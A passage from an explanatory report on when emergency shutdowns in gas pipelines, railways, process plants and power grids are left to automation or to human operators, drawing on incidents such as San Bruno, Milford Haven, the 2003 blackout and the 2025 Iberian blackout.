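The draft keeps the figure of about 30 minutes but counts it from the fault, whereas the existing principles count it from the moment the safety system starts. The guide for inspectors counts from an even later point if the operators' display is slow to show that the system is needed. The difference is small in most accidents, but it matters when a fault stays hidden for several minutes, because counting from the fault leaves the operators less time to understand it. ONR consulted the public until 18 September and expects the final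 version in December 2026 (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

### San Bruno and the pipeline valves

People have traditionally closed the valves on many gas pipelines, often after driving to them. On 9 September 2010, a large pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) burst under a residential street in San Bruno, California, and the gas caught fire. Eight people died. CPUC's *Description of the September 9, 2010, San Bruno Gas Transmission Pipe Rupture*, an early account from the state's utility regulator, reports that 37 homes were destroyed.

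The pipe burst at about 6:11 in the evening. The regulator's account makes it possible to see where the time went:

| Time | Event | Minutes since the rupture |
|---|---|---|
| 6:11 pm | The pipe bursts | 0 |
| 6:45 pm | PG&E sends a crew to isolate the pipe | 34 |
| About 7:20 pm | The crew closes the nearest upstream valve | 69 |
| About 7:40 pm | The crew closes the nearest downstream valve | 89 |

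Investigators later put the total delay at 95 minutes. The company took about a third of that time to send anyone, and the crew spent most of the rest travelling to the valves and closing them. A faster crew would have shortened only part of the delay.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the lack of automatic or remote-controlled valves, PG&E's flawed emergency procedures, and its delay in isolating the rupture had made the accident more severe. Hall (2020), testifying for the board before a California Senate committee, called the 95 minutes "excessively long" and said the delay had increased the danger to residents and emergency crews.

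The benefit of faster valves is harder to estimate. PG&E officials said at a hearing on the accident that a remote-controlled valve could have stopped the gas in 20 minutes, LAist reported. But a company engineer had earlier written in a memo, based on industry research, that most of the damage from a ruptured gas line occurs in the first 30 seconds. If so, neither a remote nor an automatic valve would prevent the initial explosion. Gas already in the pipe between two closed valves also continues to escape for some time. At San Bruno, however, the escaping gas fed a fire that firefighters could not put out until the flow stopped, so stopping it in 20 minutes would still have been much better than stopping it in 95.

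Almost twelve years later, the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration issued the rule *Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards* (2022), which requires "rupture-mitigation valves", or equivalent technology, on many new pipelines. A company must close these valves as soon as practicable, and within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. The valves can be automatic or remote-controlled, so a company can still have a person decide, as long as nobody has to drive to the valve.

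If a gas valve closes whenever pressure drops quickly, a surge in demand can trigger it even when no pipe has burst. On a cold night, this could cut off heating to a town, and technicians might have to visit each home before restoring the gas. A person in the control room can compare several pressure readings and check for reports of a fire. Closing off a burst pipe can often wait a few minutes for that check, unlike the two-second gas-pressure shutdown described earlier.

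The rule's weak point is that the 30 minutes begin when the company identifies the rupture. In justifying the rule, PHMSA cites San Bruno and a much slower response by another company, Enbridge, which took 18 hours. When Enbridge's oil pipeline burst in Michigan in July 2010, control-room staff misread the signs and restarted the pumps twice. For most of the 18 hours they did not believe that the line had burst, so a remote-controlled valve would have been of little use, and a limit that starts at identification would hardly have applied. The rule does require companies to identify ruptures as soon as practicable, but that is much harder to enforce than a fixed time limit.

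The rule also does not apply to many older pipelines. PHMSA's presentation *Valve Installation & Rupture Detection Standards* (2022) explains that it covers newly built or entirely replaced pipelines at least six inches in diameter. A court ruling in May 2023 exempted pipelines that gather gas from wells, according to a presentation by the Alabama Public Service Commission (2023). The time needed to shut off an older transmission line with hand-operated valves can therefore still depend on how long a crew takes to drive there.

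### Stopping trains before the shaking

Japan's high-speed Shinkansen trains stop automatically when an earthquake begins. An earthquake sends out a fast, fairly weak wave and a slower one that causes most of the strong shaking. Seismometers along the coast and the tracks detect the early signs. If the readings meet preset conditions, equipment cuts power to the overhead line, and the loss of power triggers the trains' brakes.

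The warning time depends on where the earthquake starts. Suppose it starts 100 kilometres from the track and 20 kilometres from a coastal seismometer. The fast wave, at about 6 kilometres per second, reaches the seismometer in a little over 3 seconds. If the system needs another 3 seconds to assess the signal and cut the power, the trains start braking a little over 6 seconds after the earthquake begins. The slower wave, which brings the strong shaking, travels at 3.5 kilometres per second and reaches the track after about 29 seconds, so the trains have about 22 seconds to brake.

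A train that loses 2.5 km/h of speed per second would slow from 270 to 215 km/h in that time. Stopping completely would take 108 seconds, but the warning is still valuable because the train would lose over a third of its kinetic energy and be less dangerous if it derailed. If a controller took 10 seconds to confirm the alarm, the reduction in speed would be almost halved. If the earthquake started 20 kilometres from the track instead, strong shaking would arrive at about the time the power went off, leaving no useful warning to review.

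Warning times have varied in real earthquakes. In the March 2011 earthquake, trains near Sendai began emergency braking about 10 seconds before the first shaking and about 70 seconds before the strongest. No Shinkansen carrying passengers derailed, although an empty train on a test run did. The warning was not the only reason, since the railway had also strengthened many of its viaducts after earlier earthquakes. In October 2004, an earthquake in Niigata started much closer to the line. The alarm gave only a few seconds' warning, and a train travelling at about 200 km/h derailed, though nobody on board was killed.

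Because the systems act so quickly, they sometimes stop trains unnecessarily. On 8 August 2013, Japan's public earthquake warning system combined data from a tiny earthquake with false data from a seafloor instrument and predicted violent shaking across a large part of the country. Railways halted trains, including some high-speed services, and no strong shaking came. Passengers lost time, but staff could check the line and restart the trains.

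Automatic braking on a railway is a much better tradeoff than an automatic gas valve on a cold night. A false stop usually delays trains by minutes or hours, while waiting for confirmation could use up the entire warning time. Railways can therefore accept a trigger that is often wrong, provided that braking doesn't itself create a serious danger. People still make the slower decision of when to let the trains move again.

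### Sorting decisions by the time they allow

The cases separate fairly well once the time available is set beside the work a person would have to do:

| Decision | Time available | What people can usefully decide |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a short circuit on a power line | About 0.07 s | The relay's settings, beforehand |
| First load shedding after a large loss of generation | About 2 to 10 s without reserves | Thresholds, reserves and which circuits to cut, beforehand |
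| Stopping trains in an earthquake | From nothing to about a minute | The trigger beforehand, and the restart afterwards |
| Cooling a reactor after a trip | Designers provide about 30 minutes | Later actions, once staff understand the fault |
| Closing valves on a burst gas pipeline | Minutes, with damage growing throughout | Whether the pipe has really burst |
| Relieving an overloaded power line | Up to about 30 minutes | Which plant or circuit to adjust |

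For short circuits and the first load shedding, the lack of time is an argument for automation in general, but it does not show that a learned controller should replace the fixed-rule devices that do this work now. An AI agent that takes 10 seconds to gather data and propose an action would be too late, just as a person would.

When an operator has minutes to decide, software can help with the slowest step, which is often diagnosis. A program that compared pressure readings along the pipeline might have located the burst in PG&E's pipe within a minute or two, and an operator could have spent the next few minutes checking the result. Such software helps only if it leaves enough time for the check, because an operator who receives a recommendation one minute before the deadline must either approve it unread or miss the deadline.

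Other decisions seem to allow no time only because nobody prepared for them. San Bruno needed a quick response, but much of the 95-minute delay came from choices PG&E had made years earlier, when it left the line without remote-controlled valves or a sound emergency procedure. Grid companies can make the same mistake. In April 2025, Spanish operators had to switch voltage-lowering reactors by hand while the voltage rose within seconds. By then it was too late to add people to the decision, but engineers could have automated the switching beforehand, and planners could have kept more voltage control ready that morning.

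Before a company gives a machine sole authority on the grounds that emergencies move too fast for people, it should find out why the time is so short. In a short circuit, the limit is physical. In many other cases, the company could gain time with more reserve, a remote control, or written permission for the operator on duty to act. It can then run drills to measure how long its staff take to respond, including on a night shift with normal staffing.

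## Whether alarms, single or combined, can be trusted to trigger a shutdown

Even an operator who has half an hour to decide depends on alarms to learn that something is wrong. An alarm prompts a person to act, whereas a trip opens a breaker or closes a valve automatically. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires operator action, usually because a measurement has passed a set limit and is moving toward an undesirable or unsafe value.

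At the gas station described earlier, the trip closes the valves when pressure in the town's pipes passes 8 bar. An alarm at 7 bar could give an operator time to correct the fault first. If the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute, the operator has ten minutes. If the control valve jams wide open and the pressure rises by 1 bar in ten seconds, the alarm is nearly useless and only the trip protects the pipes.

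Alarms and trips may also share equipment. The international standard IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers alarms from both the ordinary control system and the safety system that carries out trips. If one pressure sensor supplies both systems and freezes at a normal reading, the operator gets no alarm and the safety system does not close the valves.

### Between the sensor and the operator

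Control room software usually filters and combines signals before displaying them, and each method can hide something important.

| Treatment | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | An alarm sounds only if a level stays high for 10 seconds | A fast fault gets 10 seconds' head start |
| Grouping | One "transformer fault" light covers six signals | The light is already on when a second, worse fault occurs |
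| Suppression | The software hides low-flow alarms from a pump that is off | The pump is supposed to be running, but the software lists it as off |
| Ranking | Urgent alarms appear in red | Engineers mark nearly everything as urgent |
| Voting | An alarm sounds if two of three sensors agree | Two sensors share a fault |

A well-designed trip bypasses most of this, except perhaps a short delay and a vote. Grouped alarms are particularly poor triggers for a shutdown. "Transformer fault" might refer to a broken cooling fan or a short circuit inside the tank, and a machine that tripped on the grouped alarm would disconnect the transformer in either case. An operator can at least open the list and check which fault occurred.

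### How many alarms an operator can handle

Three documents set the usual alarm limits for refineries and chemical plants: the American standard ISA-18.2, the international IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. Yokogawa's *Implementing Alarm Management per the IEC-62682 Standard*, from a company that makes control systems, gives the standard's average as about one alarm every ten minutes for a load that is very likely to be acceptable. About two is the most that an operator can manage. Emerson, another manufacturer, hosts an article with typical targets based on EEMUA's guide:

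| Measure, for each operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 | Over 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. In IChemE's example, a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and lasts until the rate drops below five in ten minutes. An operator who gets two alarms in ten minutes has five minutes to diagnose and respond to each, but only one minute each if there are ten.

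These limits are closer to rules of thumb than to measurements of what people can do. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, calls them a reasonable starting point but says more research on operators' performance is needed to validate them. They apply to process plants, and the work in a grid control room during a storm may be different.

The explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, shows why an average is not enough. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed the plant, and staff spent about five hours trying to restore normal operation. A control valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open, so liquid hydrocarbons filled a vessel and overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously.

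In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. A day with no other alarms would still have met the target for the daily average, which is at most 288 for a single operator. Ranking the alarms by priority was little help either, because the plant's engineers had given 87 per cent of them high priority.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, says that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective and that their displays gave no overview of the process. It also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators had plenty of warnings about the fault's consequences, but the valve position reading, which could have led them to its cause, was wrong. A trip based on the vessel's liquid level would not have depended on that reading.

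Suppressing alarms might have shortened the flood. But if the software had hidden warnings that made no sense with the valve open, the operators would not have seen the ones that contradicted the false reading.

### An alarm system that failed silently

The control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped receiving alarms shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, and nobody there realised it for more than an hour. The official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, found that the alarm program had stalled while processing one event, and that new data then piled up and overflowed its memory.

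The main server running the program failed at 14:41. A backup took over automatically, but the stalled program was transferred with everything else, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed it. They did not check with the control room whether the alarms were working again, and the alarm program was still frozen.

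Most measurements were still arriving, so operators who knew the alarms had failed could have checked the displays by hand, though slowly. FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in order. At 14:32, the neighbouring company AEP phoned about a line that had tripped and reclosed. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry of it, and the operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant.

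Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and tripped. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44 per cent of its rating. Each trip pushed more current onto the remaining lines. A control-room operator told the IT staff that alarms were missing at 15:42, and the cascade began about 24 minutes later. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, it affected about 50 million people.

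The protective relays on the three lines cleared the faults without the alarm system, but the operators, who worked more slowly, depended on alarms. Investigators estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the cascade, but an operator has no reason to order that when the grid seems healthy.

MISO, the organisation that oversaw reliability in the area, received alarms for FirstEnergy's breakers, but its staff missed them. Each alarm identified a breaker but not its line, so an operator had to look up the line.

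The fault was a bug in about four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). General Electric, the supplier, said the software had run for more than three million hours at customers' sites without the bug appearing. That record supports a claim of less than one failure per million hours under the 3/N formula for trials without a failure, but the formula assumes that a failure is equally likely in every hour. A bug of this kind may be more likely to appear when many events arrive close together, which is also when operators most need alarms.

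NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) argues against naming the failed alarm processor, or a tree, as the cause, because people had made the decisions that left the grid exposed. This is fair, and one of those decisions would have been easy to change. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for its own failure, and it needed one, even though Milford Haven needed far fewer alarms. A program can send a test alarm every minute to a separate device, which sounds a buzzer if the test does not arrive.

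### What one, two or three alarms are worth

An alarm can also be false, and it is more likely to be false when the danger is rare. Suppose a detector checks a plant once an hour. Danger is present in 1 of every 10,000 hours, or about one hour every 14 months. The detector catches 99 per cent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe hours.

In a million hours there are 100 dangers, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means danger is therefore:

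99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1 per cent

A second detector helps a great deal if its false alarms are independent of the first one's. Each additional alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.99 / 0.01, or 99. After n alarms from n detectors:

odds of danger = (1 / 9,999) × 99ⁿ

The odds are about 1 to 1 after two alarms and about 97 to 1 after three. The table shows what would happen if a machine shut the plant down on each signal.

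| Signal that triggers the shutdown | Chance that danger is present | Dangers missed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 1% | About 88 a year |
| Both of two | 50% | 2% | About 1 a year |
| Any two of three | 25% | 0.03% | 2 or 3 a year |
| All three | 99% | 3% | About 1 in 114 years |
| All three, with a shared fault | 2% | 3% | About 44 a year |

In the last row, a shared fault, such as a failing power supply, sets off all three detectors together in 0.5 per cent of safe hours. In a million hours, real danger sets off all three about 97 times, and the shared fault does so about 5,000 times. Three alarms together then multiply the odds of real danger by 194, only about twice as much as one alarm does. Without the shared fault, they would multiply the odds by nearly a million.

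This example assumes that half of each detector's false alarms come from the shared fault, a much higher share than the 5 per cent assumed earlier for the gas station's sensors. But even at 5 per cent, three alarms mean danger only about 16 per cent of the time. For them to mean danger half the time, the shared fault has to be about as rare as the danger itself, and few companies have enough records to show that it is.

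A signal that is usually false may still justify a shutdown. If P is the chance of danger, H the harm that the shutdown would prevent and L the harm from a false shutdown, then tripping is worthwhile when:

P × H > (1 − P) × L

If a single alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real, a shutdown is justified only when the danger would do about 100 times as much harm as a false shutdown. Emergency braking before an earthquake could well meet that threshold, but closing a gas valve on a cold night might not.

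Most relays have an easier task than these detectors, because a short circuit changes current and voltage so sharply that a relay can have a false-trip rate far below 1 per cent an hour. The example is closer to weak signals, such as an unusual pattern that a learned model finds across thousands of measurements. A company that wants to trip on such a pattern needs to know how often it appears on an ordinary day, as well as how many past faults the model recognised.

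### Software that sorts alarms for operators

One proposed use of AI in control rooms is alarm triage, in which software decides which alarms an operator should see first. A model trained on old alarm logs can learn which alarms tend to follow from the same fault, group them, and put the likely cause at the top of the list. A system built on a language model can summarise the event and suggest a response from the company's procedures. Neither system needs authority to trigger a shutdown, but any information it hides affects the operator's decision.

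Suppose such a program had sorted the 275 alarms at Milford Haven, and that five of them mattered. If it hid 95 per cent of the others, the operators would have seen about 18 alarms in 11 minutes. That is a huge improvement but still a flood by IChemE's definition. If each important alarm had a 2 per cent chance of being hidden by mistake, the chance of losing at least one of the five would be:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 per cent

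These percentages are invented, and there is still too little published evidence from working control rooms to replace them with measured ones. Researchers mostly test alarm triage on recorded alarms or simulated plants, where they know which fault occurred. Such tests can show that a model recognises familiar alarm floods, but not whether operators find an unfamiliar fault sooner or how they behave after months of relying on the program. Skitka's flying experiment gives reason to worry about that reliance.

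A control room could measure the benefit by replaying old emergencies to its staff in a simulator, with and without the program. It should record how often the program hid an alarm the staff needed and how long the staff took to reach the right diagnosis. The replays should also include a silent failure of the program, since a frozen triage screen could mislead operators as FirstEnergy's alarm system did.

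Some precautions make sense even before such results exist. Operators should always be able to open the full list of alarms, and the program should never hide a short set chosen by engineers. Trips should take their signals directly from the sensors, so that a sorting mistake cannot prevent a shutdown.

### When someone tampers with the signals

An attacker who controls a plant's network may be able to deliberately cause the same failure as a shared fault, making every detector alarm at once or none at all. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while replaying recordings of normal readings to the monitoring system.

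Attackers can also change the device that acts on the readings without altering the readings themselves. According to an FBI notice, malware called Triton hit the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June and August 2017. These controllers were meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The US government attributes Triton to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

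CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), which calls the malware HatMan, explains that it changed the controller's built-in software while the controller was running. An attacker could then read or alter the controller's memory and run new instructions on demand. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes US analysts as saying that this alone would not upset a plant that was running correctly, because safety controllers do not run the process. Damage could occur if a second attack pushed the process into danger after the first had disabled the trip.

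In August 2017, a controller's code failed a validation check, and the controller shut the plant down safely. The *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) says this led to an internal investigation, which uncovered the malware. Without that shutdown, the staff might have learned of the tampering only when the valves stayed open in a real emergency. A yearly proof test might not have revealed it either, since an attacker can leave the trip working until the day of the attack.

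On 29 December 2025, attacks on Polish energy sites cut off contact between at least 30 wind and solar farms and their grid operators, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams. Many of the control devices still had default passwords, which the attackers used to log in and install corrupted software or delete files. In two cases they also disabled protective relays. The farms kept generating, and CERT Polska says that even losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

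Engineers often design systems to move to the safe state when a signal is lost. If the farms had been set to disconnect whenever they lost contact with the grid operator, the attackers could have stopped all 30 by breaking their communications. Designers therefore have to decide what a missing signal should trigger as carefully as they set the limit for a bad reading.

A heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents came under attack the same day. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and a water treatment system, then set passwords to keep the staff out. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

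Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the company first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. Staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the company reported the shutdown for informational purposes only. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks.

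CERT Polska describes disabled equipment and lost communications at these sites, not forged readings. The attack on the heat plant still shows how easily people can mistake a deliberate stop for an ordinary fault. Restarting equipment automatically as soon as its readings returned to normal would repeat that mistake much faster.

### Signals that are harder to fake

Measuring the same danger in different ways protects against shared faults and also makes signals harder to forge. At the gas station, a second device could measure flow through the control valve and send its reading over separate wiring. An attacker who wanted to hide a stuck valve would then have to forge both readings and keep them consistent.

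A hard-wired trip does not need software. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes the spring. Many steam turbines have a small weight that moves outwards if the shaft spins too fast, releasing a catch that shuts off the steam. No one can alter these devices over a network, but they can follow only very simple rules, and a technician has to visit the equipment to change a setting. The controllers that Triton attacked had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but it had been left in the position that allowed changes.

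Separating networks makes it harder for an attacker to reach the equipment. The attackers in Poland moved from a wind farm to the heat plant through a private mobile network that both sites used to communicate with a grid company. The network was set up to let any device contact any other, a mistake that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland. CERT Polska advises companies to allow only the connections they need. A company that can't check the security of a private network should trust that network no more than the internet.

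Separation also has drawbacks. A remote-controlled valve, which might have saved more than an hour at San Bruno, needs a connection to the control room. A company can keep that connection and still protect the trip by letting remote commands close the valve but requiring a person at the site to change the trip's limit or turn the trip off.

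## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Accurate readings can also set off shutdowns that make an emergency worse. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, and a small area of southern France lost it briefly. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for up to 16 hours.

*28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated it and published its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel included members from Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the Spanish regulator, CNMC, but experts from two unaffected grid companies led it.

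The panel found that people switched equipment by hand too slowly to stop the voltage rising, and that automatic trips at power plants then pushed it higher. These findings can support arguments both for and against automation.

### Reactive power and high voltage

The reactive power that holds up a grid's voltage comes from energy moving back and forth between pieces of equipment. A coil stores energy in its magnetic field while the current through it grows, and returns the energy as the current shrinks. A capacitor stores energy in an electric field and returns it at the opposite times, so each can take in what the other releases. On a 50 Hz grid, each stores and releases energy 100 times a second. By convention, engineers say that coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage.

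A power line does both, as Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains:

reactive power a line produces ∝ voltage²

reactive power a line absorbs ∝ current²

A heavily loaded power line absorbs more reactive power than it produces, which lowers the voltage, while a lightly loaded line produces more than it absorbs, which raises it. If the current in a line falls by 20 per cent, the line absorbs 36 per cent less reactive power, so voltage can rise just because less power is flowing.

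Reactive power can't travel far without causing large differences in voltage, so nearby equipment has to absorb any excess. The spinning generators in nuclear, hydroelectric and gas-fired plants can do this smoothly and automatically. A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power whenever it is switched on. The electronics in wind and solar plants can also control voltage, and Portugal and Great Britain use them that way. Spain instead told these plants to operate at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a set proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.

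A plant absorbing reactive power at a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about a fifth as much reactive power as the active power it generates. If 500 megawatts of such plants stop generating, the grid loses about 100 megavars of absorption (the megavar is the reactive counterpart of the megawatt). The lines that carried their output also carry less power, so they absorb less reactive power too. Disconnecting a generator helps when frequency is too high, because it removes surplus power, but it makes high voltage worse if the generator was absorbing reactive power.

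### The morning before

Wind and solar power made up about 70 per cent of Spain's generation that day, much of it in the south-west. Only ten conventional plants were controlling voltage automatically, most of them in the centre and north. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, reports that Red Eléctrica had chosen two generators to support voltage in the south-west. One became unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica didn't schedule a replacement. Fewer large generators were available to control voltage than on any earlier day of 2025.

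Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and both have an interest in how much blame falls on the grid operator. EPRI also worked from the panel's interim report of October 2025, not the final one. The review's account of what operators switched and when is still useful, because it draws on the panel's list and on recorded measurements.

There were warning signs before the blackout. On 22 April, voltage in parts of the south-west rose by about 20 kilovolts (kV) in less than two minutes and passed 440 kV on a grid designed for 400 kV. On the morning of 28 April, high voltage disconnected some large customers connected directly to the transmission grid.

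At 12:03, voltage, frequency and power flows began to swing up and down about 0.63 times a second. Bialek attributes this to the controls of a solar or wind plant that the investigators have not named. A slower swing followed at 12:19, in which generators in Spain and Portugal sped up while those in eastern Europe slowed down, and then the reverse. Each episode lasted a few minutes.

Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure and damped both swings. They reconnected ten lines, which spread the same power over more of the grid, and reduced exports to France. Because voltage had dipped during the swings, Spanish operators also disconnected some shunt reactors. All these steps raised the voltage. By 12:32 the swings had died down and voltage had settled below 420 kV, within Spain's limit.

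### From rising voltage to blackout

The table combines the times from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, with the fuller sequence of events in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The time of the complete blackout comes from *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), an academic reconstruction.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones lose another 208 MW |
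| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency is falling, and Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open. The link to Morocco has already opened |
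| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |
| 12:33:27 | The blackout is complete |

The first reductions in output were not emergency actions. Some renewable plants cut output quickly when the market price of electricity turns negative, and Spain had no general limit on how fast they could do so. These quick cuts affected frequency and also removed reactive power absorption. If the plants had controlled voltage, the cuts would mainly have affected frequency.

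Demand on local networks, measured from the transmission grid, also rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems were disconnecting in response to high voltage and their homes drew power from the grid instead. Control room operators could not see most of these systems individually.

All generators on a connected grid have to turn in step. As plants disconnected, the electrical forces holding the Spanish and Portuguese generators in step with the others weakened. Once the two sides had fallen out of step, protective relays opened the lines to France. Low inertia was an early suspected cause, but the panel tested this in simulations and concluded that even "significantly higher inertia values" would not have prevented this loss of synchronism (quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*).

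Portugal, like Spain, gets much of its power from wind and sun, but it requires renewable plants to help control voltage, and its upper voltage limit is 420 kV. No Portuguese plant had disconnected by 12:33:18, when Spain had already lost more than 2,500 MW. Portugal's grid then collapsed because it was connected to Spain's. The two grids differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that how Spain used its renewable plants mattered more than how many it had.

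### Too slow by hand

At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to the panel's briefing. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to decide which reactors to connect and switch them by hand, and they ran out of time. The voltage began to rise 57 seconds before the first large trip. The second came 19 seconds after the first, and later trips followed too quickly for anyone to read the alarms.

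By EPRI's count, operators had already taken more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, mostly on reactors and lines. In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours.

The programs that check whether a grid is secure typically run every five to fifteen minutes. An operator who makes 20 changes between two runs is relying on results that predate those changes. The Spanish operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators were supplying, according to pv magazine's report on the panel's findings. This made the problem harder to notice.

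A simple fixed rule, with no AI, can connect a reactor when voltage is too high. A relay measures the voltage, waits a moment to rule out a brief spike, and closes a switch. France already switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically. In Sweden in 2022, a short circuit lasted seven seconds, far longer than it should have, and 35 devices then switched automatically in quick succession. Voltage briefly went too low and too high, but customers did not lose power.

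Engineers have to coordinate the reactors' settings, because if they all connected at the same time, the voltage could drop too far and they would all switch off again. One solution is to stagger their delays, as is done with load-shedding relays. The first reactor might connect after the voltage has been above 425 kV for two seconds, the next after four, and so on until the voltage comes down.

The panel's simulations indicate that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. That supports automatic switching, but it doesn't show that automatically switching Spain's existing shunt reactors would have been enough. Some of the reactors were in the wrong place, and some plants tripped before the voltage on the main grid reached its limit.

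Lack of time explains only the last minute or so before the blackout. EPRI asks why operators didn't start more hydroelectric plants between 11:06 and 12:32, since many of these plants can start quickly, control voltage automatically and help to damp swings. In recordings that Endesa supplied, operators discussed the shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south and said the market's practice of using the cheapest plants first made it harder to get more. EPRI could not tell whether the operators believed they had the authority to depart from that order.

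The blackout is strong evidence against relying on people to switch reactors in an emergency, but much weaker evidence against human judgment in general, because operators had nearly an hour and a half to make a different decision that might have left the grid with a larger safety margin.

### Too quick to disconnect

High voltage can destroy insulation, so power plants need protection against it. Spain's grid had too little margin between the highest voltage it was allowed to reach and the voltage at which plants could disconnect.

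Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. The panel describes this as a level that could occur occasionally, while EPRI understood the regulator to permit it continuously. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so some had a margin of 5 kV and others had none. Under the usual European limit of 420 kV, the margin would have been 15 or 20 kV.

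Even that small margin was often missing in practice. The panel found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some plants were set to disconnect below the required voltage. Others tripped the instant they measured a high voltage, without the short delay that would have let a spike pass.

Voltage at a plant could also be high when voltage on the main grid was not. Many Spanish solar and wind farms share a substation, where a transformer connects their 220 kV network to the 400 kV grid. The transformer's tap changer keeps the voltage on the 220 kV side steady, but it usually moves only after a delay of 10 to 60 seconds, to reduce wear. Voltage on the 400 kV side sometimes rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds.

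Suppose the two sides stand at 405 kV and 240 kV, and the main grid rises to 420 kV before the tap changer moves. The lower side rises by the same proportion:

240 × 420 / 405 ≈ 249 kV

A relay on Spain's 220 kV network can rightly trip when the voltage there exceeds the 245 kV limit, even if the main grid is still 15 kV below its own limit. EPRI considers this the most likely explanation for the first disconnections, but some measurements conflict and many of the devices had no detailed recorder.

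This makes it hard to say how many of the trips were spurious. A plant that disconnected below its required voltage, with no danger to its own equipment, clearly tripped when it should not have, but the transformer in the example would be protecting itself from a real overvoltage. By the end, the main grid had also exceeded its limits, and plants were entitled to disconnect. According to an extract from the final report, republished on a blog as *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times its normal value, or 440 kV on the main grid, for 16 seconds. ENTSO-E's system for classifying incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain had no voltage violation under that system, even though this was the first European blackout caused by high voltage.

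Bialek points out that ride-through rules, which require plants to stay connected during a short disturbance, have focused on low voltage because short circuits cause it. Requiring plants to ride through high voltage as well would have slowed the cascade, but it would not have lowered the voltage, and plants can't stay connected indefinitely while their insulation is at risk. The extra seconds help only if something absorbs the surplus reactive power in that time, so longer ride-through should be combined with automatic reactors.

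### Why load shedding failed

Automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal could not stop the collapse, although the panel found that it had performed as required.
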